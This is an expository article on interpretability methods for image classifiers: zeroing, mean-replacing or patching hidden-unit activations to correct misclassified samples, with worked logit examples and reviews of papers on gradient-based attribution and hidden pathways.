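# Correcting misclassified samples by changing hidden-unit activations

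## Hidden units, class scores and misclassified samples

A neural network that classifies images computes several layers of intermediate numbers from a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. When the label is wrong, an experimenter can run the network again on the same picture, overwrite one of the intermediate numbers, and see whether the label comes out right. If it does, that number had something to do with the mistake, though it is harder to determine how much.

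Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this on a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each photograph the network got wrong, they found which of the 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer most favoured the wrong label over the true one, and set it to zero. This corrected 5,673 errors, or 26% of the total. The main text of the paper gives the share as over 30%, but only the lower figure comes with a count of images and a description of the network.

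### From image to label

The computation that leads from picture to label is the *forward pass*. Wong and colleagues cut it in two, and so do Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, a method for tracing a classifier's errors to particular internal elements. The *feature extractor* is everything up to the last hidden layer, and it turns an image $x$ into a list of $D$ numbers. The *decision layer* turns those numbers into one score for each class. An internal element that produces one of the numbers is a *unit* (many papers write "neuron"), and the value it takes on a given image is its *activation*. If $h$ stands for the feature extractor, the activation of unit $k$ is

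$$a_k = h_k(x), \qquad k = 1, \dots, D.$$

The decision layer computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class $c$. The result is the class's raw score, or *logit*:

$$z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_{c,k}\, a_k + b_c.$$

The weight $w_{c,k}$ fixes how strongly unit $k$ counts for or against class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. All the classes draw on the same $D$ activations and differ only in their weights and constants. A function called *softmax* then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

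$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. That class is the *prediction*:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c z_c.$$

To know how far a prediction is from being right, one more quantity is useful. The *margin* compares the logit of the true class $y$ with the best logit among all the others:

$$m = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c.$$

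A negative margin means the network has misclassified the image. In an invented example, a picture of a white wolf gets a logit of 4 for "Malamute", 3 for "white wolf" and 1 for a third class. Softmax gives probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, and the margin is −1. An intervention corrects the error only if it raises the white wolf's logit by more than 1 relative to the highest other logit, and a smaller increase changes the probabilities but leaves the label wrong.

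Not all papers define "margin" the same way. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) studies a network that adds up softmax probabilities over the time steps of a recording, so its margins are measured in summed probability rather than logits. The paper also uses two versions of the margin. The first is the true class's score minus the best rival's, as above. The second is the top-scoring class's score minus the runner-up's, so it is never negative, even when the answer is wrong.

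An experimenter may also intervene earlier than the last hidden layer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, describes a small network as a chain in which the input determines the first hidden layer, the first layer determines the second, and the second determines the output. A change to the second layer affects the class scores directly, while a change to the first affects them through the second. In theory, the same image and intervention always give the same output, but software can break this in practice. Dikmen found 531 label changes caused only by the order of recordings in a processing batch, which is a good reason to run the network under identical conditions before and after the intervention.

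In an ordinary ResNet-50, the decision layer has a weight for each of the 2,048 units for every class. In the opening case, Wong and colleagues replaced that layer with a sparse one, which used about 39 units per class on average, before they ran the corrections. Because fewer units contribute to each score, a single unit can plausibly account for more of an error than it would in the original network.

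### What counts as a unit

For Wong and colleagues and Ju and colleagues, a unit is one coordinate of the last hidden layer, a single number per image. Studies of convolutional networks often use a larger unit. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map with one number for every position. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, treat each filter as one unit, so the first convolutional layer of GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network they examined, has 64 units, and overwriting one of them means overwriting its entire map. A ResNet averages each final map into one number before the decision layer, so both definitions give the same units there.

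Some units respond to things that people can name. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units in a scene classifier that match object concepts, such as trees, although nobody had taught the network those concepts. Other units respond to a mix of features. Ju and colleagues found that one coordinate of a ResNet-18 responded to long diagonal lines, patterns of round holes and animal faces. Setting that coordinate to zero removes all three.

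Mixed units are one reason some researchers work with *sparse-autoencoder features* instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active on any one image. Each direction can then be treated as a unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) intervenes on a feature by encoding the layer's activations, setting the feature to zero, decoding the result back into ordinary activations, and running the rest of the classifier on them. The layer is a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so the experimenters could suppress a feature at its strongest position or at all 49. Decoding never restores the original activations perfectly, which can itself shift the scores, so the experimenters also ran images through the autoencoder with no feature suppressed, as a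 baseline.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that lowering a feature labelled "blue feathers" changed the prediction for a picture of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. This intervention made a correct prediction wrong, but an experimenter would use the same operation to correct a misclassified sample.

### Where the error comes from

What an experimenter can do about a misclassified sample depends partly on how the error arose.

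*Natural mistakes* happen on images that nobody has tampered with. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues) shows an ImageNet photograph of a white wolf that a ResNet-18 labels "Malamute", a breed of sled dog. The two animals look alike, and the network has never classified this photograph correctly.

Other mistakes come from a *spurious correlation* in the training data, meaning a pattern that accompanies a class without belonging to it. In an example from Ju and colleagues, photographs of fireboats often contain jets of water, and a network can learn to label a jet "fireboat" even when there is no boat. The standard test bed is the Waterbirds dataset. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. A ResNet-50 that Ju and colleagues trained on it in the usual way had an average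 accuracy of 91.73%, but 66.04% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. These mistakes can be hard to distinguish from natural ones, since an error that looks natural may turn out to rest on a correlation that nobody had noticed.

People can also cause errors on purpose by altering an input that the network had classified correctly. The change can be crude or too faint to see. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates how the word "tiger", written across an unrelated picture, can mislead CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Rathi and Yu added a computed pattern of invisible noise to a photograph of a wooden spoon, and GoogLeNet's classification changed from "wooden spoon" at 99.98% confidence to "ox" at 99.94%.

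Only these altered inputs come with a *matched correct run*, a forward pass on nearly the same image in which the units' values led to the right answer. The white wolf has no such run, so an experimenter who wants to know what values the units should have taken has to borrow them from another image or make them up. For errors caused by spurious correlations, an experimenter can sometimes build a counterpart. Because Waterbirds images are composites, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, were able to keep the bird fixed while removing or exchanging the background. Such a counterpart is matched, but the network may still misclassify it.

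Experiments on altered inputs also need to check whether the network classified the unaltered inputs correctly. GoogLeNet got 74.22% of the 256 unaltered images in Rathi and Yu's sample right, so it misclassified roughly one in four. For those images, restoring the values from the unaltered run can at best restore the original mistake. Dikmen's network misclassified 16 of 100 spoken-word recordings before he altered them, and he counts a return to the original prediction separately from a return to the true label.

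### Sufficient and necessary units

*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value. *Activation patching* replaces it with the same unit's activation on another input, called the *donor*. Ablation needs no donor, so Wong and colleagues could apply it to ordinary errors. Rathi and Yu could use activation patching because they had matched runs.

Ablation and patching tend to answer different questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, pairs ablation with necessity and patching with sufficiency. A unit is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome disappears when the unit's contribution is removed. A unit is *sufficient* if supplying its activation is enough to bring the outcome about. Patching tests this by copying the activation from a run that has the relevant information into a run that lacks it and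 checking whether the behaviour appears. The rest of the network still runs on the second input, so a positive result shows sufficiency only against that background.

When discussing a misclassified sample, it helps to specify whether a claim concerns the wrong label or the right one. Wong and colleagues set a unit to zero and the error vanished, which showed that the unit's activation was necessary for the wrong label, given everything else in the network, and that this one edit was sufficient for the right label. Dikmen replaced the internal activations for an altered recording with those for the clean one, and the right word came back. This showed that the clean values were sufficient to restore the word, but he states explicitly that it does not make the place where he inserted them uniquely necessary.

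When hidden units are redundant, a unit can be sufficient for a class to win without being necessary. If two units each raise the "ox" score enough for "ox" to win without the other, switching off either one leaves "ox" on top, so neither is necessary. Copying either unit's activation into a run on a different picture may make "ox" win there too, so each can be sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a result of this kind for an idealised model, with ablations that act on the weights.

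A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a language-model circuit that depends on the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting any one of three components breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary: the word representations, an attention head and a particular neuron. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone repairs the behaviour, but restoring only the word representations or only the attention head does not.

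*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers often patch a component, see the behaviour change and then call the component "the" mechanism. It argues that the experiment shows that changing the component is sufficient to change the behaviour. Calling the component necessary is a further claim, that the output on a specific input would have been different without it. For a single misclassified image, an experimenter can compare the outputs with and without the unit, but the result depends on what replaces the missing activation and what stays fixed.

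### Editing activations, inputs or weights

An activation edit changes neither the picture nor the trained network. In the spoon example, Rathi and Yu got "wooden spoon" back at 99.83% by patching a small group of connected filters, while the input remained the altered image that had produced "ox". Without the patch, the network predicts "ox" again. An activation edit can also change more than one unit. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses networks with a layer in which each coordinate stands for a named visual concept. For every ImageNet test picture, the experimenters raised the coordinates of all the concepts that the picture's labels marked as present. This corrected 41.08% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.67% of the right ones. The edit relied on labels that already describe what is in the picture, which a classifier in use would not have.

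Editing an input image affects every layer of the network. When Wong and colleagues added water to photographs of other objects, their network classified them as "snorkel". This is good evidence that water affects the label, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one hidden unit, because new pixels can change thousands of activations at once.

Editing a network's weights affects every image it later classifies. Ju and colleagues decided against directly lowering the activations of the units responsible for the errors as a lasting repair, because every class uses the same units and the change could make other predictions less accurate. They instead retrained the decision layer with a penalty that weakened the link between the chosen units and one class. In one of their tests, every training picture of a dog also contained a chair, and accuracy on dogs without chairs was 49.35%. The edit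 raised that accuracy by 12.37 percentage points.

Changing weights and changing activations can have the same effect on a single forward pass. Ahmad and colleagues intervene on a unit's outgoing connections, and cutting all of them has the same effect on that pass as setting the unit's activation to zero, because either way the unit contributes nothing downstream. But no change to the activation can reproduce the effect of cutting only the connection to "Malamute", because every class with a weight on the unit receives the new value. Some methods also combine the two approaches. *SALVE* (2025), for example, finds sparse-autoencoder features in a network's activations and then uses them to guide changes to its weights.

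## How changing one activation moves the class scores

When an experimenter overwrites a unit in the last hidden layer, the only step still to come is the weighted sum that produces the logits, so anyone who has the weights can work out the effect exactly. Suppose unit $k$ had activation $a_k$ and the experimenter writes in $a_k + d$ instead. The other activations stay the same, and the logit of each class $c$ moves by $d$ times that class's weight on the unit:

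$$z_c \;\to\; z_c + d\,w_{c,k}.$$

All the logits move at once, so the prediction depends on how they move relative to each other. The gap between the true class $y$ and another class $c$ becomes

$$(z_y - z_c) + d\,(w_{y,k} - w_{c,k}).$$

If a unit has the same weight for the true class and a rival class, changing its activation leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, even when that weight is large and positive. When the weights differ, the gap changes in proportion to $d$, the change in activation.

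Setting the unit to zero means $d = -a_k$. If $p$ is the wrongly predicted class and $y$ is the true class, this moves the gap between their scores by $(w_{p,k} - w_{y,k})\,a_k$ in favour of $y$. Wong and colleagues picked the unit for which this amount was highest.

### One inequality for each rival

Overtaking the predicted class is not enough to correct an error, since the true class has to end up ahead of every other class as well. For every $c \neq y$, the change must satisfy

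$$d\,(w_{y,k} - w_{c,k}) > z_c - z_y.$$

With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the single number $d$ must satisfy 999 inequalities, one for each class other than the true one. Classes that already score below the true class need an inequality too, because the change might put one of them above it.

If the true class has a larger weight on the unit than the rival does, $d$ must be greater than $(z_c - z_y)/(w_{y,k} - w_{c,k})$. If the true class has a smaller weight, $d$ must be less than that fraction. If the weights are equal, changing the unit does not change the gap between their scores, so a rival that is ahead stays ahead. The values of $d$ that correct the sample therefore form a single interval, from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound, or no such value exists.

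Some units can therefore correct a sample whatever its logits are. If the true class has a larger weight on the unit than any other class, every inequality is a lower bound, so a big enough increase will always work. If it has a smaller weight than any other class, a big enough decrease will always work, though the network might never produce the value required. The inequalities can conflict when some of the other classes have larger weights than the true class and others have smaller ones.

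*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses linear constraints of this kind to require that a network put a given class first. Its method changes weights rather than activations, so there are many unknowns. If the changed layer is a linear output layer, finding the smallest repair is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Changing a single activation involves only one unknown, so an experimenter can read the smallest change directly from the bounds.

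### A worked example

Take an invented network with three units in its last hidden layer and three classes, A, B and C. On one sample the activations are (2, 0.5, 1), and the constants are all zero. The weights on the three units are (0.5, 2, 1) for class A, (1.5, 0.5, 1) for class B and (0.2, 1, 2.5) for class C. The true class is A, but its logit is only 3, against 4.25 for B and 3.4 for C. The network predicts B, and the margin is −1.25. These are the results of four interventions:

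| Intervention | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Probability of A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.25 | 3.4 | 0.167 | B |
| Set unit 1 to zero | 2 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.239 | C |
| Set unit 3 to zero | 2 | 3.25 | 0.9 | 0.207 | B |
| Raise unit 2 by 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.338 | B |
| Raise unit 2 by 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.398 | A |

Zeroing unit 1 causes a *flip*, a change in the top-ranked class, but from one wrong class, B, to another, C. The unit appears to be the cause of the original error because it contributes 3 points to B and only 1 to the correct class, A, which gives it the highest score by Wong and colleagues' formula. Zeroing it does put A ahead of B. But A loses 1 point while C loses only 0.4, which leaves C ahead of A.

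No other value of unit 1 works either, because A beats B only if the unit falls by more than 1.25, to below 0.75, and beats C only if it rises by more than 1.33, to above 3.33. A's score comes closest to the top score when unit 1 is at about 1.35, where B and C are tied and A is 0.60 behind both. A's probability there is 0.216, lower than the 0.239 it gets when the unit is at zero and A is a full point behind C. A's probability is highest, at about 0.243, when unit 1 is at 0.42, but C still wins there.

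Changing unit 3 cannot correct the sample, because A and B both have a weight of 1 on it, so A's score stays 1.25 below B's at any activation value. Zeroing the unit still raises A's probability, because it lowers C's score by 2.5 and each of the other scores by only 1. B's probability also rises, from 0.583 to 0.724.

A has the largest weight on unit 2, so both inequalities give lower bounds on the change. The unit has to rise by more than 0.4 for A to beat C, and by more than $1.25/1.5 = 0.833$ for A to beat B. Raising it by 0.7 doubles A's probability to 0.338 but leaves the prediction wrong. Raising it by 0.9 corrects the prediction because it exceeds both bounds, even though A's probability only increases further to 0.398. Zeroing unit 2 would lower A's probability to 0.092. An experimenter who tried only zeroing would find that none of the three units corrects the error.

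### Thresholds that leave out the other rivals

Some published methods calculate the size of an edit from only the predicted and true classes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which uses networks with a layer of named concepts, corrects a wrong prediction by editing weights. For one chosen concept, the edit adds $\Delta w$ to the true class's weight and subtracts $\Delta w$ from the predicted class's weight. If the concept's activation is $a_k$, this narrows the gap between the two classes' scores by $2\,a_k\,\Delta w$, so dividing the gap by $2a_k$ gives the smallest $\Delta w$ that makes the scores equal. Edits of this kind to the weights of 10 of 1,000 classes raised accuracy on those 10 classes by 4%.

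This calculation ignores any third class, but a third class is less likely to interfere with a weight edit than with an activation edit. In the worked example, adding a little over 0.625 to A's weight on unit 3 and subtracting the same amount from B's puts A's score just above 3.625 and B's just below it, while C's stays at 3.4. No change to unit 3's activation can correct the sample, but this weight edit does because it moves A and B in opposite directions without changing C. The new weights also apply to other images, so the paper recommends checking each edit on a validation set.

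*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) works with networks that classify graphs, meaning sets of points joined by links. It selects graphs from one class that the network put in another, then averages the logit gap between the two classes. The intervention aims to reverse this average gap, but even when it succeeds, the graphs with the largest gaps can remain misclassified.

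*SALVE* scales down the weights associated with a feature until the class's own logit, without the constant, reaches zero. It uses the amount of scaling needed to reach this threshold as a measure of how much the class relies on the feature. The prediction usually changes at a different point. In the worked example, lowering unit 1 by 0.65 makes C's logit equal to B's, but B's logit doesn't reach zero until the unit has fallen by 2.83.

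### Why a probability depends on every class's weights

Zeroing unit 1 lowers A's logit but raises A's probability. Softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, so a class's probability can rise even when its logit falls, if the other classes' logits fall more.

Ju and colleagues give a formula for this. Write $z'_j = z_j - w_{j,k}\,a_k$ for the logit of class $j$ after unit $k$ has been zeroed, and $p'_c$ for the new probability of class $c$. The ratio of the old probability to the new one is

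$$\frac{p_c}{p'_c} = \frac{\sum_j e^{z'_j}}{\sum_j e^{a_k (w_{j,k} - w_{c,k})}\, e^{z'_j}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the unit was raising the class's probability, and a ratio below 1 means it was lowering it. The weight of class $c$ matters only relative to the other classes' weights. When the activation is positive, each class with a larger weight on the unit than class $c$ increases the denominator, and each class with a smaller weight decreases it. Each class's influence depends on $e^{z'_j}$, so a class whose score is far below the highest has little effect unless its weight on the unit is extreme.

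For class A and unit 1, the ratio is $0.167/0.239 = 0.70$. If B's weight on unit 1 were 0.2 instead of 1.5, with everything else unchanged, A would start with a probability of 0.363 and zeroing the unit would reduce it to 0.239, a ratio of 1.52. Unit 1 would then raise A's probability instead of lowering it, solely because B's weight changed. For unit 3, A and B have equal weights, so the ratio is 0.81 for both and zeroing the unit does not raise A's probability relative to B's.

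Ju and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as equivalent to the unit having the same weight for class $c$ as for the others. This is correct for two classes. With three or more, the ratio can also be 1 when the weights differ, because zeroing the unit can raise the probability of one other class and lower that of another by just enough to leave $p_c$ unchanged. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a unit is irrelevant to a class.

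Some experiments support comparing classes in this way. When Ju and colleagues retrained the decision layer, they compared a penalty that pushed the probability ratio towards 1 with a simpler one that shrank the unit's contribution to the class's own logit. Over five tests with animal photographs, the own-logit penalty lowered accuracy in three, while the ratio penalty raised it in all five. The difference was largest for a network whose training photographs showed birds only on sand. On birds without sand, the own-logit penalty lowered accuracy by 6.53 percentage points and the ratio penalty raised it by 19.27. In one test the simpler penalty raised accuracy slightly more, by 4.65 points compared with 3.22. These experiments changed weights rather than activations, so they support the formula only indirectly, but they suggest that one class's logit alone is a poor guide to what a unit does.

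### What gradients predict

Overwriting units one by one takes a separate forward pass for each, but a single backward pass gives every unit's *gradient*, the rate at which a score changes when the unit's activation changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying a unit's gradient by $d$ estimates the effect of the full change on that score.

In the last hidden layer, the gradient of the score gap between A and B is the difference in their weights, and the estimate is exact for any $d$. Gradient estimates of probabilities are not exact. In the worked example, zeroing unit 1 raises A's probability to 0.239, but the gradient estimate is 0.337. Estimates of the margin can also be wrong, because the gradient is based on the rival class that scores highest at the start. In the example that rival is B, and the estimate is that lowering unit 1 by 1.25 will correct the sample, but by then C has the highest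 score.

In earlier layers even the gap between two logits stops being a straight line. A change $d$ in an earlier unit reaches the logits through every last-layer unit that depends on it. If $\Delta a_k(d)$ is the resulting change in last-layer unit $k$, the gap between $y$ and $c$ moves by

$$\sum_k (w_{y,k} - w_{c,k})\,\Delta a_k(d).$$

The true class must still score higher than every other class, but each $\Delta a_k(d)$ now depends on the nonlinear steps between the changed activation and the class scores. The values that correct the sample may fall into several separate ranges, so trying only a few values can miss a range.

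The most common nonlinear step in image classifiers is the *ReLU*, which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off, and a change upstream can switch it. Sotoudeh and Thakur show the effect in a tiny network with one input and three ReLU units. The input could equally be an activation in the middle of a larger network. As it goes from 0 to 1, the output falls steadily from 0 to −1. At 1 another ReLU unit switches on and cancels the fall, so the output stays at −1 until the input reaches 2. Extrapolating from the gradient at 0.5 would give −2 there. Sotoudeh and Thakur then double one weight, so that the extra unit switches on at 0.5 and has twice the effect. The output now rises from that point to +1 at an input of 2, but extrapolating from the gradient just before the switch would still give −2.

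The same thing can make a predicted correction fail. Suppose an earlier unit in the worked example feeds into unit 2, so that raising the earlier unit by some amount raises unit 2 by the same amount. Suppose also that once the rise exceeds 0.5, a ReLU switches on and adds twice the excess to unit 1. For a rise of 0.9, the gradient predicts that A will beat B by 0.1. But the ReLU raises unit 1 by 0.8, so the logits are 5.2 for A, 5.9 for B and 4.46 for C, and B still wins. A is closest to B at a rise of 0.5, where it is 0.5 behind, and the gap widens with any further increase.

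Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this difficulty for weight repairs by running two copies of the network, one to determine which units are on and one to compute the values. When they change one layer's weights only in the copy that computes the values, the on/off pattern stays fixed and the output again changes linearly. An ordinary activation edit can also change the pattern, so the output may not change linearly.

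Gradients can also miss a large effect completely. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the gradient is zero for both, yet setting the larger one to zero cuts the output in half. If both inputs are 1, zeroing either one changes nothing, so intervening on one unit would also miss their importance. Gradients overestimate the effect just past a threshold. For a ReLU that first subtracts 10 from its input, an input of 11 gives an output of 1. The gradient predicts that setting the input to zero will lower the output by 11, but the output falls by only 1.

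### How large the errors are in practice

Most measurements of these errors come from language models, where researchers often rely on gradients because there are too many components to overwrite one at a time. The gradient estimate of an activation patch is called *attribution patching*. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with real patches on the connections between components and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one connection that the paper examined closely, the response curve started steep and then flattened, so the initial slope exaggerated the full change. *AtP* (2024) documents the opposite error in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words. Where attention's own softmax is saturated, the gradient is close to zero, so the estimate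 misses real effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the error comes from. If $M(a)$ is the score as a function of one activation, then for a smooth network

$$M(a+d) - M(a) = M'(a)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,d^2 + \dots$$

The gradient estimate keeps only the first term on the right. The largest missing term grows with the square of $d$, so doubling $d$ doubles the estimate and roughly quadruples the error. When the missing term is about as large as the estimate, the estimate can be wrong in size or even in sign.

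Zhang and Wang examined the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error of the gradient estimates ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2, a small language model, had 4.4 times the effect estimated from the gradient and ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient estimate. They traced most of the error to the layers after the change. The curvature of a unit's own activation function had almost no correlation with the error (0.04), and corrections based on it made the estimates worse.

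Adding the squared term reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen cases. In the other case, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the changes were so large that the curvature at the starting point was no longer accurate along the path. Splitting each change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

This remedy suits the smooth activation functions that many language models use. In a classifier built from ReLUs, such as a ResNet, a logit changes linearly with the activation until a ReLU switches on or off. The curvature is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the squared term cannot predict the next switch. The percentages from language models may also not hold for image classifiers.

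The errors are also uneven across components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, give a GPT-2 example in which four components account for 80% of the total error. They also found that on a single input, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. So they actually overwrite a small sample of components, take the median error, and adjust all the other estimates by that amount. On a larger model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the components with the largest estimates.

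Ablation-CAM, a method for image classifiers, locates the parts of a picture that matter to a class without using gradients. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the method as setting one filter's map to zero, running the rest of the network, and using the resulting drop in the class's logit to calculate a slope over the whole change. The slope therefore accounts for any switches along the way. However, the method measures only one class's logit, and a correction depends on the gap between that logit and every rival's, so an experimenter would have to record all the logits from the same run.

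## Choosing the value to write into a unit

Replacing a unit's activation $a_k$ with a value $v$ changes it by $d = v - a_k$, so the choice of $v$ determines the direction and size of the change. In the three-class example, setting unit 2 to zero moves the sample further from being classified as A, while setting it to 1.4 corrects the error. Each way of choosing $v$ also tests something different.

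### Zero, averages and scaled values

Writing in *zero* tests what the network predicts without the unit's contribution. It requires no labels or other images, but zero may be an unusual value for the unit. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet, each unit is the average of a map of ReLU outputs, so it is zero only when every output in the map is zero. If a unit in an earlier layer stays near 1 on all natural images, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and their response to one is poor evidence of how they treat real images. An internal state that the network does not reach on natural inputs is *off-distribution*. Nadaf (2026) calls zeroing off-distribution by construction in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining models that score the answers of other language models, but recommends it when no matched pair of inputs is available.

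Replacing a unit's activation with its *dataset mean* keeps the unit's typical contribution but removes its information about the particular image. The experimenter needs activations from a representative set of images, and the mean depends on which images are chosen. The mean can also be a value that no image produces. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 on one image in twenty and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5. If the unit's activation on the misclassified sample is below the mean, a replacement meant to remove information raises the activation instead.

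Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero, although researchers often treat the mean as gentler. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values in the language model Llama-3.2-3B while trying to stop it from recognising one category of encyclopedia article at a time. They tracked side effects with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. From a starting value of 7.0, perplexity rose by 5.2 when they zeroed the chosen units, by 2.9 to 3.7 when they halved them, and by 7.4 to 8.8 when they replaced them with their mean, even though the mean came from Wikipedia text. These experiments changed many units at once (30% of a layer in the main tests), so the ranking may not hold for a single unit in an image classifier.

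Halving is an example of a *scaled value*. Multiplying the activation by a factor $s$ gives $d = (s-1)\,a_k$, which tests how much the prediction depends on the strength of a signal that is already present. It requires only a choice of factor. Scaling can't test a silent unit, because zero times any factor is still zero, so it will miss errors caused by a unit failing to respond. Large factors are also risky. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point to experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

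Setting the unit to the *mean of the true class* tests whether the sample would be classified correctly if the unit behaved as it usually does for that class. This requires the true label and a set of correctly classified examples. Because the value is chosen using the label, a success is easy to overrate. If the true class has a large weight on the unit, raising the unit to the class mean can correct the sample even when its original activation was normal for that class and the error arose elsewhere.

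An *optimised value* is used to test whether any value of the unit corrects the sample, and how small a change is enough. In the last hidden layer, the value can be calculated from the inequalities that require the correct class to score higher than each rival class. In earlier layers, the experimenter has to search for it. A success is weaker evidence than with a value fixed in advance, because the value was chosen to work and may lie outside the range the network produces. A failure can be more informative, because if the inequalities have no solution, no value of the unit corrects the sample.

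### Borrowing a value from a donor

Activation patching tests whether the prediction would change if the unit responded as it does to some other input. If the input was deliberately altered, the obvious choice is to copy the activation from the unaltered original. Nadaf's library also works with ready-made pairs, because the data contain two answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The two answers usually differ in length, so the library copies activations only at the positions they share.

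For a natural error such as the white wolf labelled "Malamute", someone has to choose a correctly classified white wolf as the donor of the activation, and this choice can determine whether the error is corrected. In the three-class example, unit 2 has to exceed 1.33 for A to win, so a class-A donor with an activation of 1.4 corrects the error, but one with 1.2 does not.

The value can be copied from another photograph, called the donor. A natural choice is the correctly classified photograph most similar to the misclassified one, though the experimenter must decide whether to compare pixels or activations. A donor with very similar activations will barely change the unit. A clear, typical photograph will change it more, but it also differs in pose, lighting and background, so the unit's value may differ for reasons unrelated to the mistake. When the unit is a whole filter, position matters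 too, because the ears in the donor may be where the misclassified photograph has snow.

A sensible precaution is to patch from many donors and report the share that correct the sample. An experimenter who tries donors until one works is in effect running an optimised search, limited to values from real samples.

### A flip through a silent unit

The main objection to all these interventions is that the network may reach the right answer by a route that it never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call such a route a *hidden pathway*. They define it as any unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects the output under an intervention. Their example is a small network in which four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, feed three ReLU units:

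$$\begin{aligned}
r_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
r_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
r_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The score is $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0.25 through $r_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5 through $r_2$. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score zero. The third ReLU unit outputs zero on all four states.

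Grant and colleagues turn a class-B state into class A by adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum inside $r_1$ is then $0.375 + 0.125 - 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$, so $r_1$ is off, and the sum inside $r_2$ is zero. The sum inside $r_3$ is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, so the state scores 0.5, entirely through $r_3$. No natural class-A input uses $r_3$, so an experimenter who looked only at the label would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the way the network recognises class A.

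This edit changes three activations, but changing just one can activate the same pathway. The value of $h_3$ is 1 on every natural input. Setting it to zero in (1, 0, 1, 0) switches $r_3$ on and raises the score from 0.25 to 1.25, so $h_3$ appears to have been suppressing class A.

Off-distribution states aren't always misleading. Adding the same difference to (0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). No natural input produces this state either, but its score of 0.25 comes entirely through $r_1$, which class A ordinarily uses. Grant and colleagues also describe changes that later weights cancel completely. They consider these harmless to claims about the layer's overall effect, but not necessarily to claims about individual connections inside it.

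An edit can open a hidden pathway, where the correction runs through an unsuspected unit, only if a nonlinear step follows the edited unit. Edits to earlier layers can therefore open one, but edits to the last hidden layer cannot. A correction made in the last hidden layer may still depend on a value that the network never produces.

The damage may also appear only in some settings. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. On natural inputs, the network chooses C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the edit, 0.75 is enough, because $r_3$ also feeds C. An experimenter who tested the edit only with weak signals would miss this.

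### Range limits, real donors and distance checks

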